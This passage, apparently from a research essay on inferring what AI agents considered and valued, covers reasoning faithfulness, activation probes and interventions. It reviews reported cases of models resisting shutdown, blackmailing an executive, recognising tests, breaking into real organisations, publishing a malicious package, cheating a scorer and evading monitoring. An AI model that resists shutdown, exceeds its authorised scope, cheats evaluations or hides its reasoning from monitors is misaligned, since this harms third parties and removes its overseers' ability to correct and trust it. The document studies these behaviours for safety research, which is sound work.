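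Some consequences are easier to experience than to describe. The developer could have a model do both tasks in random order, then offer it a new example of each and ask it to choose again. If it chose sorting before but avoids it afterwards, it probably misjudged what sorting would involve. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) used parts of this design, but in separate runs. In some it stopped models just after they chose, and in others it had them carry out tasks and report their motivation. Ren and colleagues, in a 2026 study reviewed in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), fitted utilities to models' preferences about conversations instead of hypothetical states of the world.

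A model that chooses a second time may switch tasks for variety, or repeat its first choice to appear consistent. The developer can record first choices in separate runs, so that the model has no earlier choice to match. To separate the effect of information about the tasks from the effect of having just done them, the developer can also have the model in some runs read a transcript of both tasks, presented as another model's work, instead of doing them. Doing a task also shows the model only the consequences that appear while it works. An agent that deletes the folder and sees the command succeed learns that deletion is quick but not that the user had no other copy, so it may rank deletion even higher the second time.

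## What reasoning text and internal activations show about considered options

Researchers can look beyond an agent's choices and answers for evidence of what it considered. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads and writes. Either source might show whether the agent that deleted the folder had thought of archiving it.

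### Four meanings of "considered"

An observer who asks whether the agent considered archiving could mean any of four things:

- The agent can list archiving as an option when someone asks.
- The agent mentions archiving in its reasoning.
- The agent represents archiving internally, meaning that its activations carry information about archiving while it decides.
- Archiving affected the choice, meaning that the agent would have been more or less likely to delete the folder if it hadn't thought of archiving.

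Almost any current model can list archiving as an alternative to deleting files, even if it never considers archiving while cleaning up a disk. An agent can write that it could archive a folder even though it will delete the folder regardless of what it writes next. An agent can also compare two options without writing about either, and its activations can carry information that it never uses.

None of these meanings exactly matches an economist's consideration set. An agent that compares archiving a folder with deleting it, and finds archiving far worse, has considered archiving but would have deleted the folder whether or not archiving was available. Removing options from the menu detects consideration only when the choice changes, so it would miss this case.

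### What silence is worth

Let c be the probability that the agent considers archiving, and m the probability that it mentions archiving if it considers it. Assume that it never mentions an option it hasn't considered. If its reasoning doesn't mention archiving, Bayes' rule gives:

P(considered | no mention) = c(1 − m) / (1 − cm)

Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that an agent considered an option, and its reasoning text mentions 40% of the options it considers. If the text doesn't mention the option, the probability that the agent considered it falls only to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If the text mentioned 90% of the options the agent considered, the probability would fall to about 0.09.

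Reading more transcripts improves the estimate of the product of c and m but doesn't reveal c. An agent that considers archiving in half of its runs (c = 0.5) and mentions it in 40% of those (m = 0.4) mentions it in 20% of all runs. So does an agent that considers archiving in every run and mentions it in a fifth of them, and so does one that considers it in a fifth of runs and always mentions it when it does. A hundred transcripts without a mention would practically rule out all three agents, but not an agent that always considers archiving and never writes about it.

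Reasoning that mentions an option is much stronger evidence about the agent's values than reasoning that doesn't. Suppose the agent weighs the loss at either 100 or 20, and either considered archiving or didn't, and the observer thinks all four combinations equally likely. With α = 1, a deletion raises the probability of the low weight from 50% to 62%. If the agent mentioned archiving before deleting, the probability rises to 94%, because an agent with the high weight rarely deletes once it has considered archiving. If it didn't mention archiving, and m = 0.4, the probability is 58%, so the observer learned very little from the reasoning.

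### Why asking afterwards can mislead

If the reasoning doesn't mention archiving, the observer could ask the agent what else it could have done. The agent will probably list archiving whether or not it had thought of it earlier, so the answer isn't evidence either way. Asking whether it considered archiving may be no better, since the question supplies the idea and the agent can make up a plausible account from its own transcript.

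Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found an example of a question producing the thought that the model was asked to report. They told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they began its reply with a claim that it had detected one. Before they had implanted anything, the word it was most likely to name was "elephant", and a representation of elephants was already active while it read the question.

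When the researchers implanted a concept, such as lightning, the model named it in most trials. Its reports can therefore reflect its internal state, but it also gives an answer when there is nothing to report. The implanted concept was active while the model read the question, whereas a thought of archiving would have come before the deletion and would have to leave a trace that lasted until the question.

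An observer can test for false reports by asking the agent about an option it can't have considered, such as a backup tool installed only after the deletion. If the agent claims to have considered that too, its claim to have considered archiving is weak evidence that it did.

### Whether models mention what changed their answers

To estimate m, researchers need cases where they know that something influenced a model. One method is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues did this with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

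Those figures come from *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. At c = 0.5, silence would leave a probability of 38% at the lowest rate and 9% at the highest. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did.

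The rate also depends on the type of hint. The models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that gave a user's opinion, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Young cites a larger gap from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

It is difficult to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

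The inference also depends on which text the observer can see. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts contained words related to the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. At c = 0.5 and these rates, finding no mention in the reasoning would lower the probability to 11%, while finding none in the answer would lower it only to 42%. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. Answers also usually leave out most of the reasoning behind them, which could explain much of the gap. A keyword search may also count passages that repeat the hint without admitting that it had any effect.

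The observer cannot use any of these rates directly as m in the folder example. The tests cover only hints that changed an answer, while an option that the agent considered and rejected may have changed nothing. A model may also have learned not to mention using a hint, but there is no obvious reason it would have learned not to mention archiving. Runs that end in archiving offer a better estimate, because the agent must have considered archiving in all of them. The observer can calculate the share of these runs in which the agent mentions archiving before it acts. This estimate will be too high if the agent writes more about options it takes than about options it rejects.

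A model can also mention an option too late for it to affect the choice. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study that used activations to show models settling on an answer early and continuing to write reasoning. Okcu and colleagues found something similar in their grid experiment. If archiving first appears in the reasoning after the agent has settled on deleting, the agent may never have compared the two.

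Newer models don't necessarily write more informative reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well someone can detect the behaviour they are looking for by reading a model's reasoning. Astra's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

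OpenAI says that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The decrease is therefore weak evidence about what Astra leaves out when it cleans up a disk. But anyone who explains an incident from the agent's reasoning can't assume that a value of m measured on one model holds for its successor. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought, its term for the reasoning text.

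### Words that a model plans to write

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether a model represents something before writing it, because the second line has to lead up to its last word. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues, in which the first line is about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. At the end of that line, parts of the model's activations already corresponded to candidate rhymes such as "rabbit". When Lindsey's team suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the next line with "habit" much more often. The words before the rhyme changed as well, from a comparison with a starving rabbit to "a powerful habit". Injecting "green" could make the model write "green" instead, even though it doesn't rhyme.

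The planned word therefore affected the rest of the line. But the switch to "habit" doesn't by itself show that the model had considered both words, since it might have come up with "habit" only after "rabbit" was removed. Maar and colleagues also point out that the evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model.

Researchers looked for the same kind of planning in 23 open models. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they took a model's activations at the end of first lines and computed the average difference between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in the other. They then added this difference to the activations at a single position in a new couplet. The models generally switched to the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. In one couplet, Gemma 2 9B would have followed "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing", but after the change it wrote "bathed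 in a golden light". This experiment covers far more models and examples than the study of Haiku, but it concerns the rhyme a model goes on to use, so it provides no evidence about rhymes the model rejected.

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a couplet's upcoming rhyme from a model's activations at the line break. In the largest models they tested from three families, the probes did much better there than at positions in the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme.

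In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme to the other one in 63% of samples at the most effective layer, although the test used only five pairs of prompts and the margin of error runs from 48% to 78%. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which took the rhyme from the last word of the first line even though the same information was available at the line break. Someone who decodes "archive" from an agent's activations could likewise have found information that doesn't affect the choice.

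### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a wider range of unspoken content with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It scores every word in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the current activations dispose the model to say that word, now or later. Write h for the activations at one layer and position. The researchers measured how a small change in h affects the model's final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The scores are:

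scores(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into word scores, and norm rescales the numbers. Averaging over prompts picks out what the model is ready to output in general, rather than what it outputs because of one particular prompt.

To test whether these words affect the output, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that stands for one word with the part that stands for another. In a couplet about a soldier marching into the night, the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". In a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt.

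Across 50 such questions, a swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A broader test applied the same swap to different questions, such as questions about a country's capital, language and continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Failures were most common when the original concept had scored weakly in the lens. The swaps are good evidence that unspoken words can affect an answer, but the lens doesn't capture everything the model uses.

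In one experiment, a model read that its last choice had made it either happy or sad, then had to repeat that choice or switch. Both strategies appeared in the prompt, but only the one that suited the outcome was strongly present in the lens. Swapping the two strategies reversed the choice. So a rejected option can be barely detectable in the lens even when the prompt mentions it.

In the other experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of the executive's plan to shut the assistant down. Before the model replied, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threatening", but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. It looks as if the model represented blackmail as an option and rejected it, though the words could also mean only that it recognised the kind of situation the emails described.

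The intervention in this experiment suppressed a different set of words, such as "fake" and "fictional", which reflect an awareness of being tested. With these words suppressed, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore helped to prevent blackmail, but it remains unclear whether the model had considered blackmail in the original runs.

A word can appear in the lens without affecting a task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named and its example of a famous author in that language, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

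A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, although no number for the width appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared at many positions, and swapping them changed the answer. The question had put the count into a form that the model could report. Asking a model about archiving might do the same for that idea, so its absence from the lens beforehand wouldn't prove that it had no effect on the model's choice.

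It is also hard to distinguish options the agent compared from those merely related to its task using the lens. After the model read the single word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Reading about deletion could similarly bring up "archive" and "compress". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens doesn't show how concepts relate. If it shows "archive", the agent may be thinking of archiving the folder, or the folder's name may contain the word.

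Their results do suggest when written reasoning is most likely to be complete. They suppressed the strongest words in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 solved maths problems. Its performance suffered much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps contained what the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. An agent that needs several steps to work out that the backups have stopped has a similar reason to write them down. But it can think of archiving in a single step, so it may never write that option down.

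### When an internal state counts as considering

Researchers who look for beliefs inside language models face a similar problem. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. The table lists these conditions and adds a possible counterpart of each for a considered option.

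| Condition | A belief | A considered option |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | is mostly true where the model should know the truth | is present when the agent compares the option and absent when it doesn't |
| coherence | stays consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | is the same for "archive the folder" and "move the folder to the other drive" |
| uniformity | has the same form across subjects | has the same form for folders, drugs and essays |
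| use | guides what the model writes | lets the agent take the option when it is the best one |

Herrmann and Levinstein explain why no single condition is enough. In earlier work, they tested probes that identified true statements about common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found a feature that correlated with truth only in the original statements. Coherence alone can't identify beliefs either, because most Westerners' beliefs may be just as coherent as the model's own. There is some evidence that models lack uniformity, representing truth differently even for closely related kinds of statement.

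Testing whether a model uses an internal state requires intervening on that state. In one illustration, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers change its internal state to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the state guided its advice. The test is hard to apply in general because it depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs are as useful to a model trying to deceive as to one trying to inform, but the two produce different text.

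It is harder to check whether a probe detects the options a model considered than whether it detects what the model believes. Researchers can test a belief probe on statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France", but they have no independent record of which options a model compared. They could construct clear cases by asking the agent to compare archiving with deleting in some prompts and using others that have nothing to do with storage. But a probe trained on these cases might learn only whether the prompt is about files, much as the earlier probes failed to learn truth. Considering archiving also requires more than representing the concept, because the agent has to represent archiving as something it could do now and compare its value with the value of deleting.

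The condition of use also needs a different test. Suppressing the agent's representation of an option it would firmly reject shouldn't change its choice, so researchers would first have to make the option attractive. Suppose the agent that weighs the loss at 20 values deleting at 9, and a faster drive raises the value of archiving from 8 to 11. If the agent compares the two, it archives in 88% of runs at α = 1. If researchers suppress its representation of archiving, it should almost always delete. This result would show that the representation lets the agent choose archiving when archiving is best. It would not show that the agent had considered archiving with the slower drive, because learning about the faster one could have given it the idea.

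## Testing explanations by changing the prompt or the situation

An observer who can rerun the folder task can change what the agent reads before it chooses. Each explanation of the deletion predicts that some changes will stop it and that others will make no difference. The observer might add one of five messages to the task:

- Option: there is room to archive the folder on another drive.
- Loss: this might be the only copy.
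- Inference: the folder's automatic backups have stopped.
- Probability: one in twenty folders like this one has no other copy.
- Stakes: the files are worth three times as much as the agent had assumed.

The table gives the share of runs that end in deletion when α = 1. It assumes that the agents believe the messages, that those that start to think about copies estimate the risk correctly, and that the last message triples the weight each agent puts on the loss.

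| The agent | No message | Option | Loss | Inference | Probability | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never considered archiving | 99% | 5% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| never conceived of an only copy | 88% | 88% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 88% |
| puts q at 0.01 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 5% | 27% |
| did not connect the facts | 88% | 88% | 88% | 5% | 5% | 88% |
| weighs the loss at 20 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 27% |

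No two rows are the same. The agent that weighs the loss at 20 responds only to higher stakes, because the other messages contain nothing new to it. The agent that puts q at 0.01 also responds to higher stakes, but the probability message makes it archive.

Some messages convey more than one fact. An agent told that one folder in twenty has no other copy also learns that a copy can be missing. An observer who sent only this probability message would see three of the five agents switch and couldn't tell them apart, so each message needs its own set of fresh runs. A hundred runs per message are enough to estimate each share to within about 10 percentage points, and the smallest change in the table is 46 points.

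An agent can also have two errors at once. Suppose it never thinks of archiving the files, never thinks that they might be the only copy, and deletes them in nearly every run. Naming archiving lowers the deletion rate only to 88%, and mentioning the loss lowers it only to 99%, but sending both messages lowers it to 5%. An observer who tried the messages only one at a time might wrongly conclude that the agent didn't care about the files. Testing every combination of the five messages would take 32 versions of the task.

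### When a mention acts as an instruction

The table accounts only for the information in each message. A user who remarks that a folder might be the only copy also seems to be asking the agent to be careful, so an agent that doesn't mind losing the files may still archive them to do what the user seems to want.

Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that an agent is unaware of the danger or indifferent to it. An unaware agent switches to archiving 90% of the time after a mention of the danger, and an indifferent one switches 40% of the time. If the agent switches, Bayes' rule gives:

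P(unaware | switch) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69

If the system doesn't switch after the reminder, the probability that it was unaware falls to 0.14. Not switching is therefore stronger evidence of indifference than switching is of unawareness.

Repeating the test helps only if the observer knows how often indifferent agents follow hints. At these rates, with that figure at 40%, nine switches in ten runs would make unawareness almost certain. If the figure were 85%, the same result would be very weak evidence. More runs give a better estimate of how often this agent switches, but not of how often an indifferent agent would.

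One control is an equally prominent but irrelevant warning, such as one in the same place and tone that says the drive may respond slowly. Suppose any warning makes deletion seem worth 1 less. For the agent that weighs the loss at 20, the irrelevant and relevant warnings then both lower deletions from 73% to 50%. For the agent that never conceived of an only copy, the irrelevant warning lowers deletions from 88% to 73%, while the relevant one lowers them to 2%. Wang and colleagues used this kind of control when they gave agents a note of the same length that left out the hazard.

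The control is imperfect because a warning about a slow drive barely hints at what to do with the folder, so an indifferent agent that wants to please the user may respond only to the relevant warning. To make the fact less like a request, the observer can put it in the environment, such as in a log the agent reads while it works. If the agent archives after the user's remark but deletes after reading the same sentence in the log, it probably took the remark as a request, though it may instead have trusted the user more than the log. The observer has to check that the agent opened the log. The log must also state the conclusion, because an agent that fails to connect facts would otherwise miss it.

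The opposite confusion occurs when a developer states a limit on what a model should do as a fact about what it can do. Before some cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. This was false, and it gave the models a reason to think any website they reached was simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than claims about what the model can access. An instruction still applies if the environment is set up wrongly.

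### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 the research group Palisade gave language models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, the journal version, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all interfered with the shutdown in some trials. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even when they were explicitly told not to.

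Google researchers ran a similar experiment, mainly on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find out whether the model was protecting itself or misreading its instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. If it first tried to save its answers, the run counted as noncompliant.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied |
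|---|---|
| the next request will shut it down | 7% |
| the same, with advance notice that it must allow this | 84% |
| allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| the same, and it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| to shut down after it has finished the problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. In 89% of the runs where Gemini disobeyed despite advance notice, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

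A clearer instruction tells a model what the user wants, but it is also a stronger command. A model that mildly prefers staying on might obey it but resist a weaker one. Letting the model finish first is a better test, because it removes the conflict with the task without strengthening the command. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. No failures in 1,000 runs suggests a true failure rate below about 0.3%. The threat of replacement is weaker evidence, because the researchers added it to a version in which Gemini already complied every time. A small effect would have been easier to see in the version with 84% compliance.

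Palisade's title also attributes the resistance to unfinished tasks, so the two sides disagree little about whether the models are trying to survive. It is less clear whether a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its task has misread its instructions or put the task above them. Palisade's clearer wordings reduced resistance without ending it, and they also worked less well when the Google team tried them. Models were less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Ambiguity about which instruction takes priority could explain part of this, but it is a less convincing explanation for a model that interferes in 97% of trials after being explicitly told not to.

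The right explanation may differ between models. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. An average over all thirteen would hide the difference between a model that occasionally gets confused and one that nearly always interferes.

### Blackmail and whether the model said it was real

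In 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment much like the one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive who planned to replace it in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested.

The model resorted to blackmail less often when it said the situation was a test. If it had blackmailed because it thought nobody could be hurt, it should have done so more often in those cases. A likelier explanation is that recognising a test led the model to behave as it thought the testers wanted. If so, its good behaviour in obvious tests is weak evidence of how it weighs harm elsewhere.

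But Anthropic sorted these runs by what the model said and did not assign the belief at random. A model that has already decided against blackmail may be more likely to say that the emails look staged. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence of causation because they directly changed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. They found an effect in the same direction, but it was much smaller and in a different model.

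Anthropic also tested a version in which the assistant had no explicit goal and was told that its replacement would have the same priorities. If models had blackmailed the executive only to protect their goals, these changes should have removed the motive. Most models still blackmailed him. However, some wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement, so the new prompt hadn't convinced them. Others reasoned that their own removal must be bad for the company. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. When a change to the prompt has no effect, it is worth checking that the agent believed it before inferring anything from the result.

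### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The report attributed the break-ins mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

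In September Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office had also pressed the company for evidence other than transcripts. Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task, but now described two faults: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish the task.

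Its greatest concern was an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When separate copies of the model were shown each result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of the results.

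The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the comparison exaggerates its bias. The original model had read a false statement that there was no internet access, so it had a legitimate reason to doubt what it saw. The separate copies had not read that statement. Investigators also asked the copies directly whether each result was real, while the original model's reasoning did not consider this 27% of the time.

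Changing the transcript gave better evidence. Anthropic restarted the model from a point shortly before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, as often as before. Similarly, the folder agent that weighs the loss at 20 keeps deleting after it learns the probability. When a line in the environment stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

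Together, the two results would put bounds on how much the model cared about the harm, if it acted on the probabilities it stated. Let G be the value of finishing the task, H the harm if the target is real, and p the probability that it is. Continuing is worthwhile when G is greater than p × H. In one follow-up, the model put p at 5% and continued, which implies that H was less than 20 times G. It mostly stopped when it was certain the target was real, which implies that H was greater than G.

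This is a rough limit, partly because the model's next step was only preparatory. The 5% estimate was also unstable. When the investigators asked why it was continuing, the model lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%. At 1%, H could be almost 100 times G, so the lower estimate made the same action look compatible with much greater concern about harm. Across all the follow-ups where the model had admitted some risk, it retreated from the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

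In another of Anthropic's tests, the investigators explicitly reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since, even though the reminder was still in its context. None of the five folder agents would behave like this, because their beliefs and utilities don't change when they take another step. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions gave it momentum to continue.

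An unreleased research model responded more strongly to what it believed. In the incident, it recognised a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that part of the transcript, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. The investigators then inserted sentences into its reasoning:

| Sentence inserted | Stopped within ten steps |
|---|---|
| none | 5.5% |
| a neutral sentence | 14% |
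| the situation is real | 100% |
| the internet is simulated | 0% |

The neutral sentence serves as the irrelevant mention. An interruption alone may have had a small effect, but most of the change came from the content. The model stopped once it reasoned that the target was real, so the main fault was in how it formed its belief.

That fault may still have come from what the model valued. When Anthropic gave the model a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model always used it within four steps of finding that its original target was gone. Without that option, the model may have talked itself into continuing because it saw no acceptable way to stop. But a prompt that describes how to stop also suggests that stopping is welcome, and Anthropic did not report a control for this.

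Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This suggests that it had mistakenly believed it had permission, although it was reckless not to check, and the clues may have worked as hints.

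In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A test like this can't distinguish a model that would stop if the target were real from one that would find a reason to call a real target simulated.

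OpenAI's agents had a different mistaken belief when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to calculate the secret answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. No such scorer existed, so they could have passed by submitting those answers.

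The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and helping other agents was a motive for 21. In a separate check of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended. A few limited what they did for ethical reasons, and one declined to take part, but such concerns rarely changed behaviour.

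This suggests the agents made both kinds of error. They were wrong about the scorer, and they knowingly went beyond what they were allowed to do. If someone had told them that nobody would check their transcripts, many might have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would probably still have cheated. The investigators could not run this test because they had no access to the main model. They relied instead on the agents' written reasoning and had no time to check the 100 classifications in detail.

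### Consistent and random errors

A developer who can rerun a task many times can also ask how much of the error is the same in every run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this to ask whether failures look more like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour differs between runs. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

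Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Errors were more random on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared long and short runs on the same question. Errors were still more random in the longer runs, although accuracy was about the same.

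Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that capable systems working on hard tasks will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

The split between bias and variance measures how consistently an agent fails, but it doesn't identify the cause. If a deletion scores 1 and the right choice scores 0, an agent that deletes with probability P has an average squared error of P. Bias contributes P² of this and variance contributes P × (1 − P), so the consistent share of the error is P. This share is only 5% for the agent that makes no error of judgement, because its rare deletions are slips. It is 73% for the agent that weighs the loss at 20 and 99% for the agent that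 never considers archiving.

The agent with the blind spot looks most like one with a wrong goal. Archiving is missing from its consideration set in every run, so it makes the same bad choice each time, as though deletion were its goal. A fixed false belief, a missing option or ignorance can also produce the bias-dominated failures that Hägele and colleagues describe as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. A model can give the same wrong answer to a science question every time without having the goal of being wrong. All four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, but the model's behaviour changed when it encountered clues about authorisation.

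Random errors don't rule out bad values either. The agent that weighs the loss at 20 deletes in 73% of runs when α = 1 and in 95% when α = 3, so its error becomes more consistent although its values are the same. Another agent has the right values but thinks of archiving in only 28% of runs. Its error is 73% consistent and 27% random, the same split that the first agent has at α = 1.

The split is more useful for choosing a remedy. Suppose a developer runs an agent three times and acts on the majority choice. For the agent that makes no error of judgement, deletions fall from 5% to under 1%. For the agent that weighs the loss at 20, they rise from 73% to 82%, because voting removes its occasional good choices along with the slips. Voting also doesn't help the agent that never considers archiving, but a message that names archiving lowers its deletions from 99% to 5%. Of the remaining error,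 95% is random. The agent that weighs the loss at 20 deletes as consistently as before when given the same message.
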